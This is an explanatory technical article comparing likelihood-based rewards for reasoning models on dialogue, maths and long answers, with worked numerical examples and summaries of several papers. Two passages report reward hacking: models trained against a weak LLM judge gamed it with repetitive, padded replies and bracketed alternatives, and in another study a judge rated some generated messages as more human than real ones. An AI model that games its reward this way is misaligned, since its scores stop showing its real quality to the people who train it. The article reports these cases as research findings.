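$$\log p(g \mid x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[p(g \mid x,z)\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log p(g \mid x,z)\big]$$

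The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms. Suppose the model is equally likely to write either of two pieces of reasoning, and the human reply has probability 0.2 after the first and 0.02 after the second. The average probability is 0.11, and its logarithm is −2.21. The average of the two logarithms is −2.76, which is the lower bound.

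Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* that the gap, here 0.55, is a KL divergence. It measures how far the model's usual reasoning is from the reasoning one would infer after seeing the human reply. It is zero if the human reply is equally probable after any reasoning.

The gradient of the lower bound has two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\nabla \log p(g \mid x,z)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\big(\log p(g \mid x,z) - b\big)\,\nabla \log p(z \mid x)\big]$$

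The first term trains the model to give the human reply, as in ordinary supervised training but with the reasoning added to the context. The second term is reinforcement learning, which makes a piece of reasoning more probable if its reward is above $b$, the average reward for that context. In the example, the first piece of reasoning is 1.15 above the average and the second is 1.15 below it.

Tang and colleagues' method, JEPO, brings the bound closer to the ideal objective by sampling several pieces of reasoning and averaging their probabilities before taking the logarithm. With two samples, the bound in the example rises from −2.76 to −2.48, and with more samples it approaches −2.21.

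### Why one human reply per context can be enough

The one-to-many problem seems to apply here too. If a friend suggests a film and the human reply in the data is a refusal, a model that expected an acceptance gets a low score, although accepting would have been fine. But for log-probabilities, these penalties balance out over many conversations. If $q$ is the true distribution of human replies to a context, the average score is

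$$\mathbb{E}_{g \sim q}\big[\log p(g)\big] = -H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where $H(q)$, the entropy of the human replies, doesn't depend on the model. The average is therefore highest when $p = q$, meaning that the model gives each reply the probability with which people say it. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

Suppose that 70% of people accept the invitation to the film and 30% refuse.

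| Model's probability of accepting | Average log-probability | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 99% | −1.39 | 0.70 |

The average log-probability of human replies is highest when a model gives each kind of reply as often as people do. But the average probability keeps rising as the model favors the most common kind more heavily. This average is the chance that the model's reply is of the same kind as the human one, which is roughly what a word-overlap reward measures. A model trained on word overlap therefore learns to give the most common kind of reply every time, even with more data.

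Dividing the log-probability by the length of the reply also means that the model that scores best no longer matches the distribution of human replies, $q$. The best distribution is instead proportional to $q(g)$ divided by the number of tokens in $g$. For example, if people give a two-token reply and a ten-token reply equally often, the model that scores best gives the two-token reply 83% of the time.

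The same context rarely appears twice in the data, so the model has to learn the proportions from similar conversations. Even with unlimited data, it would only learn what people say, which isn't always the best reply. If 40% of passers-by give wrong directions to the station, the model with the highest likelihood score also gives wrong directions 40% of the time. Training on preferences could reduce that share if the raters know the correct directions.

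### A test on everyday conversations

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) aimed to simulate people, and matching what people say is the right target for that. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, to predict the next line in DailyDialog conversations. Cutting each conversation at every turn gave them about 76,000 training examples, each with one human reply. In the version with rewarded reasoning, the model wrote 16 pieces of reasoning per context.

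They also used an LLM judge to train two models, one that reasoned before replying and one that didn't. The judge compared the model's reply with the human reply and scored how similar it was in meaning and how much of the human reply's information it preserved.

Two people compared each model's replies to 100 contexts with the human-written replies, without knowing which was which. For each pair, they chose the more natural and appropriate reply or declared a tie.

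| Training | Mean log-probability of human replies | Win rate against human replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Supervised | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Rewarded reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| LLM judge, no reasoning | −4.4 | No wins |
| LLM judge, with reasoning | −10.2 | No wins |

The log-probabilities are presumably per-token averages, since −1.24 for a whole reply would mean the model had a 29% chance of generating it word for word. As a per-token average, −1.24 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.29, up from 0.18 after supervised training and 0.03 at the start.

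Both kinds of training on human replies clearly improved the model, but it is much less certain that rewarded reasoning produces better replies than supervised training. Two people each judged 100 items, so the gap of 2.5 points amounts to five of 200 judgements, and the margin of error on each win rate is about ±7 points.

The difference in log-probability is larger, but that doesn't necessarily mean the conversation is better. In one of the paper's examples, a person has lost their cat, and the model with rewarded reasoning replies: "I've got a cat too. She's very cute." Gandhi and colleagues consider this empathetic. Someone might well say it, but a preference-trained reward model could reasonably give it a low score.

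Gandhi and colleagues found that a strong KL penalty made training collapse, so they trained without one. Without a penalty, a model rewarded for the likelihood of its own replies learns to put all its probability on one reply. Using the likelihood of human replies prevents this, because a model that is certain of one reply gets a very low reward whenever people say something else.

### Was the judge the problem?

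The judge-trained models failed because they learned to exploit the judge. With reasoning, the reward rose to about 1.8 out of 2 while the replies became long and repetitive. The models restated details of the conversation, asked needless questions and copied recent lines. They also put alternative replies in brackets, a crude way around the one-to-many problem, since one of the alternatives may match the reference. Filters and a reward for suitable length stopped some of these tricks but led to new ones.

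The judge was another copy of the same 3-billion-parameter model. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use for training. So the result is stronger evidence about weak judges than about judges in general. Shi, Liu and colleagues got good results from an 8-billion-parameter judge with references, but they used it to choose among answers for DPO, which gives a model less opportunity to exploit the judge.

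In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger judge and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained Qwen3-8B to write a particular user's next message, either in a chat with an assistant or on Reddit, and compared three rewards. The first was the average log-probability per token of the user's real message after the model's reasoning. The second was a 397-billion-parameter judge's rating of how similar the model's message was to the real one, and the third was the same judge's rating of which message the real user was more likely to have written.

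The log-probability reward did worse than both judge-based rewards in ratings by Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the researchers left it out of their human test. In that test, people picked the model's chat message over the real one 50% of the time after training with the similarity reward, 57% with the other judge-based reward, and 49% after supervised training alone. Training with a judge therefore doesn't have to ruin a model's replies. In early runs, the judge rated some of the model's messages as more human than the real ones, a case of reward hacking, so the researchers capped the reward.

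Wang and colleagues removed the supervised term from the gradient, so they didn't quite test Gandhi and colleagues' method. They found training more stable without the term, but the model then learned from the reward only how to reason, not how to phrase the message. The rating that decided the comparison also closely resembled the third reward, but not the similarity reward, which also beat log-probability.

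Wang and colleagues object to both log-probability and similarity rewards because they score a model against a single real message, when the same person could have said many other things. Most of this objection doesn't apply to log-probability because, as explained above, a model gets the best average score by spreading its probability over the plausible messages.

### Four rewards on short answers

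Most research on this kind of reward concerns questions with a reference answer, not small talk. In the formulas below, the reference $g$ has $m$ tokens, $g_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $g_{<t}$ are the tokens before it.

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Log-probability | $\log p(g \mid x,z)$ |
| Probability (VeriFree) | $p(g \mid x,z)$ |
| Average probability (RLPR) | $\frac{1}{m} \sum_{t} p(g_t \mid x,z,g_{<t})$ |
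| JEPO | $\log \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} p(g \mid x,z_i)$ |

VeriFree's reward, $p(g \mid x,z)$, is the model's expected score if it sampled an answer after its reasoning and got one point for matching the reference exactly. Computing this probability directly removes the randomness of sampling an answer.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared these rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 on MATH, a set of maths problems with short answers. "Right or wrong" is the standard reward, which checks whether the model's own answer is correct. The first two columns of numbers give the accuracy with greedy decoding and with answers sampled from the model's probabilities.

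| Reward | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) | Perplexity of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.2 | 16.6 | 8.92 |
| Right or wrong | 55.9 | 55.4 | 8.25 |
| Log-probability | 56.8 | 44.2 | 1.55 |
| Probability | 56.5 | 53.3 | 5.85 |
| Average probability | 57.4 | 47.3 | 1.97 |
| Supervised training, no reasoning | 18.3 | 12.0 | 1.99 |

With greedy answers, all four rewards work about equally well. JEPO, which the researchers ran with fewer samples per question, was also level with the others. Piao and Park (2026) got a similar result in *GeneralThinker* on seven maths and science benchmarks, where a log-likelihood reward and a right-or-wrong reward both averaged 31.5%. On four general-knowledge benchmarks, the likelihood reward was slightly ahead, with 36.4% against 34.6%.

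A model trained with the log-probability reward loses 12.6 points when it samples its answers, as one would expect from a proper score. If the model is 60% sure of an answer, it should give that answer a probability of 0.6, so sampling produces a different answer 40% of the time. The probability reward instead pushes the model towards certainty. The resulting model scores well when sampling but has poor perplexity, because it is sometimes certain and wrong.

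Greedy decoding solves this problem in maths, but in small talk it would bring back the stock replies, such as "I don't know", which can be the most probable reply even for a model that matches people perfectly. A chatbot trained on human replies therefore has to sample to talk like a person, and it will then make the same mistakes as people, just as often.

### Why plain probability fails on long answers

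The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks exponentially with length. Before training, Qwen2.5 gave the tokens of human-written proofs an average log-probability of −1.18. At that average, a 200-token proof has a probability of about $10^{-103}$. If some reasoning raises the average to −1.02, the proof becomes about 300 trillion times as probable. A reward equal to the probability would still be only about $10^{-88}$, which is zero for practical purposes, whereas the log-probability rises by 33, which is a strong signal.

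The next table shows this for the same Qwen model on proofs and on Alpaca, a collection of instructions with mostly long, free-form answers. Reasoning lengths are in tokens and include about five tokens of formatting.

| Reward | Proofs: perplexity | Proofs: reasoning length | Alpaca: perplexity | Alpaca: reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.27 | 226 | 4.04 | 84 |
| Log-probability | 2.77 | 5 | 2.44 | 17 |
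| Probability | 3.27 | 225 | 3.66 | 17 |
| Average probability | 2.78 | 10 | 2.46 | 15 |
| JEPO | 2.78 | 14 | 2.45 | 17 |
| Supervised training, no reasoning | 2.77 | 5 | 2.44 | 5 |

On proofs, the probability reward taught the model nothing. On Alpaca it helped Qwen a little but made the other model, Llama 3.2, worse.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem in *RLPR* by averaging the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. They compare a three-token reference with probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 to one with 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The second product is five times as large as the first, but the average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. They consider the smaller change an advantage, since the first token may be improbable just because the model would have used a synonym. To measure what the reasoning contributes, they also subtract the reference's score without any reasoning.

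With Qwen2.5-7B, RLPR averaged 53.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 49.4% for VeriFree and 52.6% for a right-or-wrong reward. VeriFree was trained only on references shorter than seven tokens, so the two methods used different training data.

For conversation, ignoring a single token is riskier. In "No, I'd rather stay in tonight", the first word carries most of the meaning, and the rest is fairly easy to predict once the model has seen it. If the model's reasoning wrongly leads it to expect an acceptance, the probability of "No" falls, but the average over all tokens may hardly change. Average probability also isn't a proper scoring rule, because the model scores highest on each token by putting all its probability on the most common continuation.

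### Why the reasoning disappears

On long answers, the log-probability reward only matched supervised training, and the model almost stopped reasoning. The results are connected because the second term of the gradient has no effect without reasoning, which leaves only the first term, ordinary supervised training.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that the starting model predicted the reference better directly after the question than after its own reasoning. When the model produced several chains of reasoning for the same question, the longer ones also tended to make the reference less probable. Reinforcement learning compares these chains with one another, so it favours the short ones. On maths problems the reasoning also became shorter at first, but its length then recovered, presumably because working out a problem helps to predict its answer.

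A stronger KL penalty and a penalty for short reasoning both preserved the reasoning, but the human answers became less probable. When the model was first trained to produce the reference answers after reasoning, its reasoning settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the results were still no better than those of supervised training.

They have no complete explanation. One of their suggestions is that a model can do some of its reasoning internally while writing a long answer, so reasoning beforehand helps less.

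The lower bound may be another cause. In the film example, suppose the model decides in its reasoning to accept 70% of the time and refuse 30% of the time, and its reply follows that decision with 99% probability. It then accepts and refuses almost exactly as often as people do, so its true average log-probability is −0.61. But the lower bound is −1.94, because it scores each decision separately against human replies that often went the other way. A model that gives "accept" a probability of 0.7 without deciding first gets −0.61 on the lower bound too. The reward therefore discourages the model from deciding before it replies, so Wang and colleagues' objection to matching a single message partly applies here.

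Maths problems don't have this difficulty, because the right decision is the same every time. JEPO should be less affected by it, because it first averages over several pieces of reasoning. With Llama on proofs, JEPO kept 34 tokens of reasoning, compared with 9 for the plain log-probability reward, but the other three comparisons show no clear difference.

Tang and colleagues did beat supervised training on proofs. They used JEPO with models of 8 and 70 billion parameters and trained for about ten times as long as Kwiatkowski and colleagues. They needed the supervised term, because without it the results stopped improving at a worse level. On short answers, a small weight on that term worked better, because a large one led the model to memorise the answers regardless of the reasoning. JEPO also didn't work well on proofs when they divided the log-probability by length. But on proofs they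 measured only how probable the human-written ones became, so it is unknown whether the model's own proofs improved.

These results make the gain from reasoning in everyday conversation harder to interpret. Gandhi and colleagues started from the same Qwen model as Kwiatkowski and colleagues, but got a clearly better log-probability from rewarded reasoning than from supervised training. Replies in DailyDialog are short, which may make reasoning more useful, or Gandhi and colleagues' supervised training may have been suboptimal. They don't report how long the reasoning was after training, which would help decide between these explanations.

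### Scoring the chatbot's own reply

A reward model has to score replies, but all four of these rewards score only the reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) comes closer to scoring the reply itself. The model writes an answer, and the reward is the probability that it would produce the reference given that answer. A correct answer in different words should make the reference more probable, so it earns partial or full credit where an exact-match reward would give none. The method performed well on maths and other subjects.

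The one-to-many problem would fully return in small talk. Suppose that after accepting the invitation to the film, the model gives other acceptances a probability of 95% and refusals 5%, and that after refusing, it gives the reverse. If 70% of the human replies are acceptances, accepting earns an average reward of 0.68 and refusing earns 0.32. Training on this reward would teach the chatbot to accept every time.
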